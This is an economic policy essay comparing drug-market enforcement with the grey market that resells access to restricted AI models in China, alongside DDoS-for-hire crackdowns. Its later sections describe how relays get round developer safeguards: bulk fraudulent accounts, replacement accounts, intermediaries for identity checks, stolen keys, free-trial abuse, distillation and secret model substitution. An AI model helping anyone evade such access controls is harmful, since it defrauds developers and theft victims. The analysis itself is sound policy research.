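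Several slower changes could explain these earlier declines. Fewer people were starting to use opioids, and existing users learned to take smaller doses or to smoke instead of inject. Treatment and naloxone, a medicine that reverses overdoses, became easier to get. Deaths from stimulants and other drugs also fell, which a shortage of fentanyl ingredients would not directly explain. According to a post for the Cato Institute, Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal suggest that the pandemic hastened the deaths of the most vulnerable users and left fewer people at high risk, though they do not rule out a supply shock as well.

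Purity, urine tests and users' complaints all suggest that a shortage accelerated the fall in deaths from late 2023, though it probably did not start the nationwide decline. The link to China is the least certain, because it rests on the comparison with Canada and on a crackdown whose start date nobody outside the Chinese government knows.

### Signs that fentanyl supply is recovering

Overdose deaths from all drugs fell from 105,007 in 2023 to 79,384 in 2024. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Drug overdose deaths fall in 42 states* gives a provisional count of 69,973 for 2025, and Dasgupta estimates 66,937 for the year to April 2026. But deaths rose in 430 counties in the year to March 2026 (Jennings, 2026, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*).

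In the West, supply appears to have recovered. Tanz and colleagues found that fentanyl concentrations in patients' urine there fell by 59.3 percent between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268.4 percent in the next two years, ending about 50 percent above the early 2023 level. Dealers in the region were also switching from counterfeit pills to powder, which is usually stronger. Deaths began rising in several western states in late 2024.

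The switch to powder could explain some of that increase without any change in the supply of ingredients. Still, producers who could not get the ingredients would struggle to sell a stronger product for two years. In the rest of the country the shortage, if it is one, has lasted about three years, longer than most shortages that followed ingredient controls. Maryland Today's *Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths* notes that the shortage has outlasted experts' expectations even though producers have access to other chemicals and methods.

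Other sources of supply already exist. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes an American intelligence assessment that names both China and India as primary sources of fentanyl ingredients. An employee of a Chinese chemical manufacturer told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the company still sold controlled chemicals, though less than before, to customers including some in Mexico, and that doing so was "not much trouble". Producers could also switch to nitazenes, potent opioids that require different ingredients. According to *'It's scary!' DEA's Florida drug lab sounds alarm* (LaGrone, 2026), the DEA's Miami laboratory has reported a return of fentanyl and of carfentanil, a much stronger related opioid.

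The Chinese controls also depend on relations between the Chinese and US governments, which often quarrel. Liu (2026) told the US House of Representatives that neither President Biden's diplomacy nor President Trump's tariffs had yet produced a lasting system of enforcement with fully measurable results.

### Enforcement spread thin

The larger a market is, the less a given police force can do to it. Suppose a city has 100 sellers and police arrest 50 of them a year, so each seller faces a 50 percent risk of arrest. If the trade grows tenfold, to 1,000 sellers, and arrests grow fivefold, to 250, the risk per seller halves to 25 percent. Mark Kleiman called this "enforcement swamping". It may be one reason drug prices fell in the 1980s while imprisonment was rising. The growth of the cocaine trade may also have made selling heroin safer, because the same police had to deal with both.

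Falling risk attracts more sellers, which reduces the risk further. This can create a tipping point, a size below which a market tends to shrink and above which it tends to grow. Suppose people in this city will sell only if their yearly risk of arrest is under 30 percent. With 250 arrests a year, the tipping point is about 833 sellers. A market of 1,000 sellers is above it and will keep attracting newcomers.

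To reverse the growth, police would need to make more than 300 arrests a year. At 350, a seller's risk of arrest is 35 percent and sellers start to leave. If arrests stay at 350, the risk reaches 44 percent when 800 sellers remain. If police went back to 250 arrests while there were still 900 sellers, the risk would be 28 percent and the trade would grow again. But once the trade had shrunk to 100 sellers, 50 arrests a year would keep it small, a seventh of the 350 used in this example to shrink the large market.

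Real markets have other features that keep them small or large. When few people use a drug, buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other, and users face more disapproval. In a large market, buyers know several sellers, and dealers leaving prison can replace those going in. Police can find and arrest people more cheaply in a large market, but each arrest has less effect.

New markets may also lack experienced suppliers. Caulkins and Reuter explain that high-level dealers mostly learn the trade from other dealers, so their number can grow only gradually. If the number of users doubles every year while supply capacity grows by half, after four years there are 16 times as many users but only about five times as much capacity. Removing a major supplier at that stage reduces sales, whereas ten years later the remaining suppliers could order more to make up the loss.

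In most models of drug markets, the tipping point is low, perhaps a tenth or a fifth of the size the market would eventually reach. A market can therefore pass it before the public or the police see a problem.

The theory is persuasive, but there is almost no direct evidence that early enforcement works. Small markets produce little data, and nobody can observe the mass market that enforcement may have prevented. PCP, GHB and mescaline have never become as popular as cocaine or marijuana. Police may have stopped them from spreading, or people may just like them less.

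Methamphetamine in Missouri is a more suggestive example. The drug was already popular on the West Coast in 1995 but became common in Missouri only later, although people there were probably no less inclined to use it. Legal products usually spread across the country much faster, so enforcement may have delayed its arrival there by a decade or more.

Four drug epidemics also stopped growing at about the time of a major shortage: heroin in the United States in the 1970s, cocaine in the United States around 1990, heroin in Australia in 2001, and heroin in Britain after the Taliban banned opium growing in Afghanistan. The shortages may have ended the rapid growth, or growth may have been ending anyway. All four remained mass markets.

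### A test for proposed supply cuts

The cases suggest four conditions under which a supply cut is most likely to last:

| Condition | What to find out | Where the condition was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Few providers | How much of total supply the targeted providers handle | Street sales of cocaine, with about a million sellers |
| Slow replacement | How long others took to fill the gap after earlier cuts | American methamphetamine, where prices recovered within a year or two |
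| No close substitute | Which other inputs, sources or goods could serve the same buyers | Fentanyl ingredients, which India also supplies |
| A market still small | How much enforcement there is per seller, and whether the trade is growing faster | American cocaine in the 1980s |

The first three conditions determine how many sales a cut prevents. The loss, in months of normal sales, is the share of supply removed, times the months it takes to replace, times the fraction of lost sales that substitutes do not cover. If a chemical company that supplies 60 percent of a trade takes ten months to replace, and other chemicals make up half the loss, the market loses three months of normal sales.

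A supply cut may not last even when a trade has few providers, because those firms may dominate only by being the cheapest, with dozens of others ready to step in. Before a cut, investigators should ask who else could make the product at a higher price and how long they would take to start. The same applies to legal inputs, such as chemicals or the computing hardware that AI runs on.

The size of the market determines whether sales recover when supply returns. In a large, established market, buyers are still waiting when the ingredient or route becomes available again. In a small one, a long enough gap may scatter buyers and sellers before anyone can rebuild the trade, as may have happened with LSD. Only LSD plausibly met all four conditions, and it has the least data of the cases. The Australian heroin shortage lasted for years in a mass market, so a cut can be worth making even when some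 conditions are missing, but its planners should expect the effect to be temporary.

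## Lowering demand or moving it to legal sellers

When supply cuts don't last, a government can try to change buyers' behavior. It can persuade them to stop, treat them, punish them, or let them buy from legal sellers whose sales it taxes.

Lowering demand or moving it to legal sellers can take revenue away from illegal sellers, which a supply cut often fails to do. Suppose the price elasticity of demand is −0.5 and a government wants people to buy 10 percent less of a drug. If it restricts supply, the price has to rise by about 23 percent, and sellers take in 11 percent more. If it persuades people to buy 10 percent less at the old price, sellers take in 10 percent less.

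### Persuading, treating and punishing buyers

Becker and colleagues argue that persuasion can be worthwhile even where enforcement is not. Persuasion reduces purchases without raising the price, so its value doesn't depend on the elasticity of demand, and a smaller trade costs less to police. They also suggest that persuasion makes the remaining demand more elastic. The opposite seems just as likely, since the people easiest to persuade would probably also have been the first to quit when the price rose. Their argument also applies only to campaigns that work.

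Treatment could reduce sales a lot if it reached the heavy users who buy most of the drugs. If a tenth of users buy 60 percent of a drug, and treatment halves the purchases of a quarter of those heavy users, total sales fall by 7.5 percent. But few users get help. Health Canada's *Canadian Cannabis Survey 2024* found that 12 percent of past-year cannabis users had impaired control over their use, and that only 3 percent of people who had ever used cannabis more than once had received professional help.

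Punishing buyers doesn't enrich sellers, but evidence from marijuana suggests it reduces use only modestly. The punishment itself also does harm, which Becker and colleagues count against the policy. And there are usually far more buyers to catch than sellers.

Police have tried to reduce demand for attack-for-hire services by targeting their customers. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, describes a December 2016 operation in which forces in 13 countries arrested 34 people and cautioned 101 suspects. The operation's effect is impossible to isolate because, five weeks earlier, a large hacking forum had closed the section where these services advertised. Attacks stayed below trend for 13 weeks after the closure.

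Vu and colleagues note that police generally prefer to pursue the operators, because they believe most customers are minors. Many customers wrongly think that using the services is legal, so a warning may stop some of them. Police have since begun to contact far more buyers. The Brussels Times's *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) reports that seized databases gave police information on more than three million accounts.

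### Why a tax can cut consumption more than a ban

A tax can raise the price as much as a ban does, but the government receives the extra money and can spend it on something useful. This affects how far a government should go. Suppose a drug costs $10 a dose to supply, people would buy 1,000 doses at that price, and the elasticity is −0.5. Each dose also does $30 of harm to people other than the buyer. Leaving aside the cost of police and prisons, Becker and colleagues' conditions for the best policy give these results:

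| | Free sale | Best ban | Best tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 | $15 | $40 |
| Doses sold | 1,000 | 816 | 500 |
| Buyers' total spending | $10,000 | $12,250 | $20,000 |
| Resources used up by the trade | $10,000 | $12,250 | $5,000 |
| Tax revenue | $0 | $0 | $15,000 |

Tightening the ban until the price rises from $15 to $16 would prevent about 26 doses. The harm avoided would exceed what those doses were worth to their buyers by about $375, but the trade would use up about $400 more in resources, so the ban isn't worth tightening past $15. With a tax, the resources used fall as consumption falls, and the government can keep raising the tax until it equals the $30 of harm.

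If the harm were $20 a dose or less, it would be best not to ban the drug, but a tax equal to the harm would still be worthwhile. Including the cost of enforcement makes the ban look worse. A government that ignored enforcement costs could impose a harsher ban and reduce consumption further. The comparison also treats a dollar of tax revenue as worth a dollar to society.

The result depends on effective punishment for sellers who don't pay the tax. In the example, police must keep the cost of supplying an untaxed dose, including the risk of punishment, above $40. Becker and colleagues expect this to be cheaper than enforcing a ban because sellers have a lawful alternative, so police will have few evaders to catch if the threat of punishment works.

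They also cite a counterargument by the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer. Under a total ban, finding the goods is good evidence of a crime, whereas under a tax police may have to prove that nobody paid it. A government also may not be able to make untaxed selling as expensive as it would like. In the United States, an enormous increase in punishment raised the price of cocaine by only an estimated 5 to 15 percent.

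The other assumption is that legality doesn't raise demand much, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on this is unclear. Jacobi and Sovinsky predicted a 48 percent increase for marijuana in Australia. If the ban in the example held demand down by the corresponding amount, people would buy about 552 doses under the ban at $15, still more than the 500 under the tax. But if untaxed sellers could supply the drug for $25, the legal price could not go much higher, and people would buy about 632 doses. The tax would then reduce consumption by less than the ban would.

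### Alcohol after 1933

The Twenty-first Amendment ended national prohibition in December 1933. Becker and colleagues' account of who survives in an illegal trade implies that bootleggers should then have lost most of their customers. They were good at evading or bribing the police, but they presumably had higher production costs than lawful brewers and distillers, since otherwise they would have dominated the industry before the ban.

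Lawful companies took back most of the trade, but illegal distilling survived in some places. The Twenty-first Amendment let states keep their own bans, and Mississippi kept one until 1966. Elsewhere, untaxed whisky could still sell for less than legal whisky.

Recorded drinking just after repeal was even lower than Miron and Zwiebel's estimate for the later years of Prohibition. This fits the assumption that legalizing a good need not raise demand for it much. But the Depression also held drinking down, and official figures may have left out alcohol people still bought from bootleggers.

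### Cannabis in Canada

Canada legalised cannabis for non-medical use in October 2018, partly to draw customers away from illegal sellers. Health Canada asks users each year where they usually get it:

| Usual source | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal shop or website | – | 37% | 64% | 72% |
| Illegal shop, website or dealer | 28% | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| Friends, family or acquaintances | 60% | 39% | 21% | 15% |
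| Home-grown | 7% | 6% | 8% | 5% |

The move to legal shops took several years and had levelled off by 2023. The figures also make the illegal trade look smaller than it is. *Transitions to legal cannabis markets* (Hammond, Hong and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Canadians spent C$6.72 billion on cannabis in the year to September 2022, of which C$5.23 billion, or 78 percent, went to legal sellers. Its estimate of legal spending was within two percentage points of the government's sales records.

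Illegal sellers therefore received 22 percent of the money in a year when only 4 percent of users named them as their usual source. Some people who mostly use legal shops also buy elsewhere, and those who buy illegally may buy more than average. By 2024 users reported spending about $53 a month on legal cannabis and $8 on illegal, an illegal share of about 13 percent. Illegal spending had been $47 in 2020, but Health Canada changed the question in 2023, so part of the drop may come from that change.

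Age limits explain some of the remaining trade. Among users aged 16 to 19, 41 percent usually bought from a legal source, compared with 75 percent of those aged 25 and over. Many of the teenagers were too young to buy legally, and 45 percent of the age group relied on friends, family or acquaintances. Users were also asked what most influenced where they bought, and 30 percent chose convenience, 23 percent price, 22 percent a safe supply and only 16 percent a wish to follow the law. Some people may also buy illegally by mistake, since 56 percent of Canadians said they didn't know how to recognise a legal website.

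The share of Canadians who had used cannabis non-medically in the past year rose from 22 percent in 2018 to 27 percent in 2020, then stayed near that level through 2024, when it was 26 percent. In Quebec it rose from 14 percent in 2018 to 17 percent in 2025, according to the Institut de la statistique du Québec's *Québec Cannabis Survey 2025*. Both increases are about a fifth, well short of 48 percent. Some of the rise might have happened without legalisation, and people may be more willing to admit using a drug once it is legal. Health Canada's *Canadian Substance Use Survey* found that use among those aged 15 to 24, the group critics of legalisation worry about most, fell between 2023 and 2025.

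### Cannabis in California

Legal sellers have done much worse in California. The California Department of Cannabis Control's *California Cannabis Market 2024 Report* (2025) estimates that Californians consumed 3.8 million pounds of cannabis in 2024 and that licensed businesses supplied 1.4 million of them. It puts the licensed share at about 40 percent, up from 33 percent in 2019 but unchanged since 2021. Licensed production grew by more than 70 percent between 2020 and 2024, but demand also grew.

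One reason is the cost of operating legally. Until 2022 the state charged growers a tax of $161 a pound on cannabis flower. Licensed growers' output was worth about $720 a pound wholesale in 2024, so the same tax would have taken more than a fifth of its value. Some counties still take up to 10 percent of a grower's revenue. Licence fees also pay for the department's enforcement, so action against illegal growers raises costs for the legal businesses it is meant to help.

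Buyers also need legal places to shop. The report predicts that lowering local taxes and restrictions would allow more shops to open and attract more customers. The California Department of Cannabis Control's *2024 Market Report Summary* (2025) also attributes continued demand for illicit cannabis to local, state and federal bans.

The federal ban stops licensed growers from selling across state lines, but illegal growers do so anyway. They produce an estimated 11.4 million pounds a year, about three times what Californians consume. Most of it leaves the state, according to MJBizDaily's *Legal California cannabis production increases by double digits, report says* (2025). Illegal production is about as large as it was before legalisation. California's legal shops don't draw customers away from illegal sellers in states where cannabis is still banned, so California could serve all its own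 residents legally and still have a large illegal industry.

The evidence from Canada and California supports a limited version of Becker and colleagues' argument, that most buyers will move to legal sellers when shops are easy to reach and the price is competitive. But neither case shows that a tax reduces consumption more than a ban does. Use rose in Canada, and California had to suspend a tax to help its licensed growers compete.

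### Warning people who search for attack services

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements aimed at people aged 16 to 24 who searched for attack-for-hire services. The advertisements warned that such attacks were illegal. Vu and colleagues put the cost at a few thousand pounds.

Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months. Collier and colleagues compared them with attacks on American targets, which had followed a similar pattern. Between 2017 and the campaign, the slope of the British trend line fell from 3.2 to −0.1, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. British attacks stayed flat until August, when they jumped and began to grow again.

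The campaign seems to have worked mainly on newcomers. In *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (2021), Collier, Thomas and colleagues point out that existing customers don't need to search for a service and would rarely have seen the advertisements. That would explain why attacks levelled off instead of falling, and why the effect ended so soon, since new teenagers start searching every month.

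The evidence covers only one country over six months. The campaign also began just after a British court sentenced a 19-year-old for his part in a large attack service. British attacks fell by about 20 percent after the sentencing, but for only three weeks, so the sentencing can't explain why attacks stayed flat for six months.

The evidence that later ad campaigns worked is less convincing. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, studied seven campaigns that ran in 2021 and 2022 in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. They used data on more than two million attacks to compare these countries with six European countries that had no campaign. They found mixed results and concluded that the advertisements were not clearly effective in the short term.

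Grouping attacks by the victim's country may hide part of the advertisements' effect. In one service's records, only 48 percent of the attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands, so Dutch advertisements could not have reached the people behind the rest. Google also ended the Norwegian campaign early over an alleged breach of its rules. Such campaigns are still worth repeating at the British price, but police would probably have to run them continuously and should not count on matching the 2018 result.

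### Goods with no acceptable legal version

Governments can't offer a legal version of every good. Making child abuse imagery involves abusing a child, and the target of a hired attack has not agreed to it. A tax would not change either fact. Becker and colleagues' theory also implies this, because the best legal quantity is zero when a good does more harm to others than it is worth to its buyers.

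The remaining option is to offer buyers a similar, legal alternative. Someone who wants to know whether a server can withstand heavy traffic can test one they own. The British programme Cyber Choices and the Dutch programme Hack_Right steer young people interested in hacking towards legal uses of their skills. Similarly, a free open-weight model may satisfy some people who would otherwise pay a criminal seller for AI. These alternatives suit people who are curious or want to learn, but they offer little to someone who wants to hurt a particular victim.

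For those buyers, governments have to rely on warnings, treatment and punishment. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite an experiment in which some warning messages halved visits to a website for barely legal pornography. In other experiments, warning banners did not reduce the number of break-ins to computer systems, though some intruders left sooner. Automated programs, which warnings can't deter, may have carried out many of those break-ins.

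## Testing the theory on resold access to restricted AI models

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, does not sell them in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives national security as the reason. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI also does not give software developers in China, Russia or Iran direct access to its models. Many people in these countries still want the models, and relays resell access to them.

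Most of the barrier to access is company policy, although Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) describes it as a US government ban. The government put export controls on two Anthropic models but lifted them by the end of June 2026. Relay operators who break a developer's rules usually risk losing accounts, not going to prison. The risk of punishment, which accounted for much of the price of cocaine, is therefore small for most relays.

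### Buyers, sellers and the size of the trade

The buyers are mostly ordinary users. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian lists professors, students, programmers, hobbyists and businesses. Some Chinese AI companies also buy access for distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three of them had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

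Merchants obtain accounts in bulk, relays pool the accounts and forward requests, and smaller resellers buy access wholesale. According to Qian, most participants handle only one or two of these stages.

Team Cymru, a security company that scans the internet, has the best measurement of the trade's size. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days and later more than 80,000. These figures count servers, not sellers, since one business can run many. More than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to one group of 304 relays and uploaded about 14 terabytes in eight days. Heavy uploading could be a sign of distillation, but Team Cymru could not read the requests, and ordinary coding tools also upload a lot because they resend long files with each request.

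Demand appears to follow new models. Chainalysis found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise in the days after an American model launch, though it could not confirm why. Anthropic saw the Chinese company MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

Other claims about the trade rest on weaker evidence. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of about 30 tenants in one Beijing office building resell access. 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a Korean newspaper column, passes on the same outlet's estimate of the number of sellers. The table shows where the main claims come from:

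| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| More than 80,000 relay servers | Team Cymru's internet scans |
| 40 percent of relays accept cryptocurrency | Chainalysis' survey of 100 relays |
| 24,000 fraudulent accounts behind three distillation campaigns | Anthropic's own records |
| Thousands to tens of thousands of sellers | An estimate in The Information |
| Six resellers in one building | One occupant of the building |
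| Ordinary users make up most of the market | Qian's informal conversations and desk research |

Evidence on revenue is weaker still. An anonymous forum user called distillation a multi-billion-yuan business, but people in the trade have reason to boast.

### An audit of unofficial services

Zhang and colleagues carried out the most careful study of what relays deliver. Among papers from two major AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 whose published code called a commercial AI model, and 21 of those used an unofficial service. They then searched public code for the web addresses of those services and found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

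The researchers then tested eight models on each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints (the addresses to which a program sends requests for a particular model). To identify the model behind each endpoint, they asked it a set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one being sold. Another three matched the right model, but their answers differed from its usual ones by a suspicious amount.

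The 11 failures do not all look like attempts to save money:

| What the answers resembled | Endpoints |
|---|---|
| A small open-weight model | 4 |
| An older version, or one without extended reasoning | 3 |
| A larger or newer model than the customer ordered | 4 |

A seller has little reason to supply a better model than the customer paid for, so some mismatches may come from careless routing or errors in the test. On endpoints the researchers had set up themselves, the test wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest ones and missed 5 percent of the dishonest ones. At a 3 percent false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so test errors alone are unlikely to explain 11 failures.

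All three services passed the identity check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, but the model answered only about 37 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the relays, compared with 84 percent through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays supplied the real model but limited how much it reasoned before answering, which would reduce their costs.

Four of the 17 services had closed by the time of writing. The researchers do not know why, and they had not contacted any sellers, so the closures are not evidence that enforcement works. They also warn against applying the identity results to the 14 services they didn't test. Both Qian and 안 mistakenly write that the team audited all 17.

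### When buyers cannot check the model

A customer who orders an expensive model and gets answers from a cheap one may never notice, especially if their tasks are easy. One endpoint sold as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave answers resembling those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. In the researchers' direct tests, the two models scored 44.6 and 42.9 percent on graduate-level science questions, a difference few users could notice, but 14.4 and 3.3 percent on competition mathematics.

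This can drive out honest sellers, as the economist George Akerlof explained in his 1970 paper on "lemons", or bad used cars. Suppose buyers would pay 30 cents for a given amount of use of the real model and 10 cents for the same amount of the substitute. An honest relay's costs are 20 cents and a cheat's are 5. If half of the relays are honest, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 20 cents, and honest relays just cover their costs. If only 40 percent are honest, he will pay at most 18 cents and honest relays lose money. Once they leave, only the substitute remains, at 10 cents or less.

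Paying more does not protect buyers. Across the 24 endpoints, Zhang and colleagues found no significant relationship between a relay's price and how much less accurate it was than the official service. The sample is small, but individual cases are also discouraging. One service charged 9 percent more than the official price for American models, and four of its eight endpoints failed the identity check. Another charged about 30 percent less for those models, and only two of its eight failed.

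Some sellers now display badges to claim that their models have passed verification, and independent websites offer to test relays. If the tests are reliable, honest relays could win customers back. Published audits could also persuade some people to stop using relays altogether. Distrust makes buying less attractive without raising sellers' revenue, so it could shrink the market in a way that account bans may not.

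### Why relays undercut the official price

Drug prohibition makes cocaine cost several times what it would in a legal market, but relays often charge 70 to 90 percent less than the developer. According to Qian, the usual price is one yuan, or about 15 cents, for usage that officially costs a dollar. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) tracked prices at 49 relays and found a median discount of 97.8 percent at the cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of official usage for 425 yuan, or about two cents per dollar. Lenhard mistakenly treats the yuan as dollars and gives the rate as 13 cents.

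Some resold access is heavily discounted, but some costs more than the official price. In December 2025, the three services in the audit charged between 0.29 and 7.25 times the official price, depending on the model.

Part of the explanation is theft. Cocaine has to be produced, and each dealer pays the one before him. A thief pays nothing for the television he steals, so he can sell it for less than a shop would and still earn enough to justify the risk of arrest. Some relays likewise sell access that somebody else has paid for. 凤凰网's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* story, reports that Google's security analysts found access to American models on criminal markets at discounts of up to 97 percent.

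Companies that use AI are one source of stolen access. Microsoft (2026) describes attacks on business AI systems that exposed the keys those businesses use to reach a model. The developer then bills the victim for the thief's usage. In a case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks, though for their own attacks rather than for resale.

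Relays also misuse free trials, at the developer's expense. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified 513 public software projects that turn free access to an AI website or app into a general service for other programs. Of these projects, 93 percent date from 2026. Of the 62 AI services whose terms the researchers examined, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved. Not every project leads to a sale, so these figures show how widely available the tools are, but not how much relays depend on them.

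Relays that share subscriptions exploit a gap between two official prices. Developers charge software companies for each token, a unit of text usually shorter than a word, but they also sell monthly subscriptions with large allowances. If a $200 subscription allows usage that would cost $2,000 by the token, a relay that divides the whole allowance among its customers pays 10 cents for each dollar's worth of usage at the per-token price. The developer may have set the subscription price expecting most subscribers to leave much of their allowance unused.

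A relay can also save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model. At the official prices in the audit, GPT-5-mini costs a fifth as much as GPT-5, so switching from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini would cut the relay's costs by 80 percent. Some relays may also overcount tokens. If a relay charges 80 percent less per token but bills for twice as many tokens as the customer used, the real discount is 60 percent.

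Finally, a relay can sell its customers' data. Every question and answer passes through its servers, and records of programmers at work are valuable for training other models. In May 2026 Qian could not verify that relays sold these records systematically, although several Chinese developers said the real profit came from the data. In September, according to 안, Anthropic reported that the Chinese AI company SenseTime had bought records of relay users' conversations with Claude. Anthropic also accused MiniMax of running a relay through a separate company. 안 discloses a business partnership with MiniMax. An AI developer that wanted the data might sell access at a loss.

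Nobody outside the trade knows how much each cause contributes. These invented figures show how they could combine when a relay sells usage that would officially cost one dollar:

| | Share of requests | Cost per official dollar | Effect on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared subscriptions | 50% | 10 cents | +5.0 cents |
| Free trials and stolen accounts | 20% | 2 cents | +0.4 cents |
| Cheaper model under a false name | 30% | 20 cents | +6.0 cents |
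| Replacement accounts | – | – | +5.0 cents |
| Staff and servers | – | – | +3.0 cents |
| Sale of customers' data | – | – | −4.4 cents |
| Price at which the relay breaks even | | | 15.0 cents |

### What survives of the risk theory

Becker and colleagues' price formula starts from what it would cost to supply a good legally. That is a reasonable guide to a drug seller's own production costs, but not to a relay seller's, because developers, theft victims and customers who do not get what they ordered bear part of the cost. The prediction that a ban makes a good more expensive than its legal version therefore fails for relays.

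The rest of the theory can still hold if we start from the relay's own costs. In the example, the relay charges 85 percent less than the official price, and a third of what it charges goes to replacing banned accounts. A cheap relay can therefore still charge a lot for hiding. Free entry also seems to fit the theory, since the software is public and relays compete openly on price.

The theory's account of business size may also apply to relays. Chinese rules require AI services to register. Most relays ignore this without punishment, but Qian reports that the risk of punishment grows with the size of the business. That would discourage relays from becoming large, much as a similar risk discourages drug dealers.

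The low price also limits what legalisation could achieve. Some customers use relays because they have no lawful access, and others because relays are cheap. If Anthropic opened sales in China, it might win over customers who care about reliability and privacy, but it could not match the prices of a competitor that does not pay for the model. Its task would therefore be harder than the one Canadian cannabis shops faced. Zhang and colleagues suggest cheaper access for academics, and open-weight models that people can run themselves when they don't need the most advanced ones. Those measures would address both motives for at least some buyers.

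### Bans and replacement accounts

When Anthropic bans one account, another takes its place, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Just Security reports that replacements appeared within hours. 안 describes specialist businesses that supply a new account within 24 hours of a ban. Google's analysts found that some sellers on the criminal markets they watched offered "guaranteed access", which meant free replacement login details if the developer closed the first account.

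Such a guarantee moves the risk of a ban from the customer to the seller. Sellers would be unlikely to offer it if replacement accounts were expensive for them. But sellers may not keep the promises they advertise, and none of these sources measures how much customers' usage fell after a wave of bans.

Banning an account also leaves the relay in business, like a smuggler who loses a cargo but stays out of prison. Bans can still raise a relay's costs if they come quickly enough. Suppose the developer in the example catches accounts twice as fast, so that replacing them costs 10 cents instead of 5. The break-even price would rise from 15 to 20 cents, still 80 percent below the official price. If the elasticity of demand were −0.5, customers would buy 13 percent less but spend 15 percent more. Demand may well be more elastic, because Chinese models offer a lawful substitute, but nobody has measured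 it.

Identity checks have produced a similar response. Anthropic asks new users for a phone number and a foreign payment card. In September 2025 it excluded companies with majority owners in China, wherever they operate, and in April 2026 it began asking some users for an identity document and a live photograph. Qian found that intermediaries had emerged to get customers past each kind of check. These intermediaries trade in other people's identities, which also contributes to ordinary fraud, so a stricter check can harm people who have never used AI.

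Every intermediary wants payment, so the checks should have raised relay prices, but there is no clear sign that they did. In the months after April 2026, both Lenhard and Google's analysts still found discounts of around 97 percent. However, Anthropic applied the newest check only to some users, and the two sets of prices cover different sellers. A relay that was short of accounts could also keep its price and supply a cheaper model, as a heroin dealer who is running short dilutes the drug. To test the prediction properly, a researcher would need to buy the same model from the same relays before and after a new check, and verify each time which model they supplied.

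### The search for a bottleneck

Relay software is unlikely to be a bottleneck, because relays use several programs and all of them are public. Anyone who already has a copy can keep using it if the original disappears. Nearly all of the first 10,867 relays in Team Cymru's scan used two programs by a single developer, but a scan most easily finds software it can recognise. Lenhard found that almost every relay he examined used one of two other programs, and Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of their 17 services used open-source systems, mainly the two in Lenhard's survey.

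Hosting is no more concentrated. Team Cymru found its first group of relays on 457 networks, none of which hosted more than about 11 percent of them. If the largest host removed all of its relays, nearly nine-tenths of the group would remain, and the removed relays could move to other networks.

The developer's own service is a bottleneck, because every request to the genuine model must pass through it, but it is hard to block relays there without also blocking honest customers. Suppose 10,000 of a developer's million accounts belong to relays, and a check catches 90 percent of those but wrongly blocks 1 percent of honest customers. It would close 9,000 relay accounts and 9,900 honest ones. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, similarly argues that the export controls on Anthropic's models would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they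 effectively stopped everyone from using the models.

### Proposals to prosecute resellers

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that the resellers are breaking the law and that the US government already has the tools to pursue them. It describes sellers who advertise openly and take payment through mainstream Chinese services, which suggests that they do not fear prosecution.

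Drug research gives this proposal some support, since Caulkins and Reuter concluded that modest enforcement achieves most of a ban's effect on prices. Relays currently face less than modest enforcement, so a first round of prosecutions might have more effect than another increase in American drug sentences. One arrest on Silk Road 2.0 scared off many small sellers, and prosecuting relays could work in a similar way. If prosecutors also made it riskier to supply accounts in bulk, they would raise costs for many relays at once.

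Uren expects American efforts to disrupt the market to have little effect, because it is profitable, its participants adapt, and many of its sellers and customers are in China, where American police can't arrest them. He considers direct action against particular Chinese companies more promising, but doubts that the US government will risk harming relations with China. In June 2026 it held off adding more than 100 Chinese companies to a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions.

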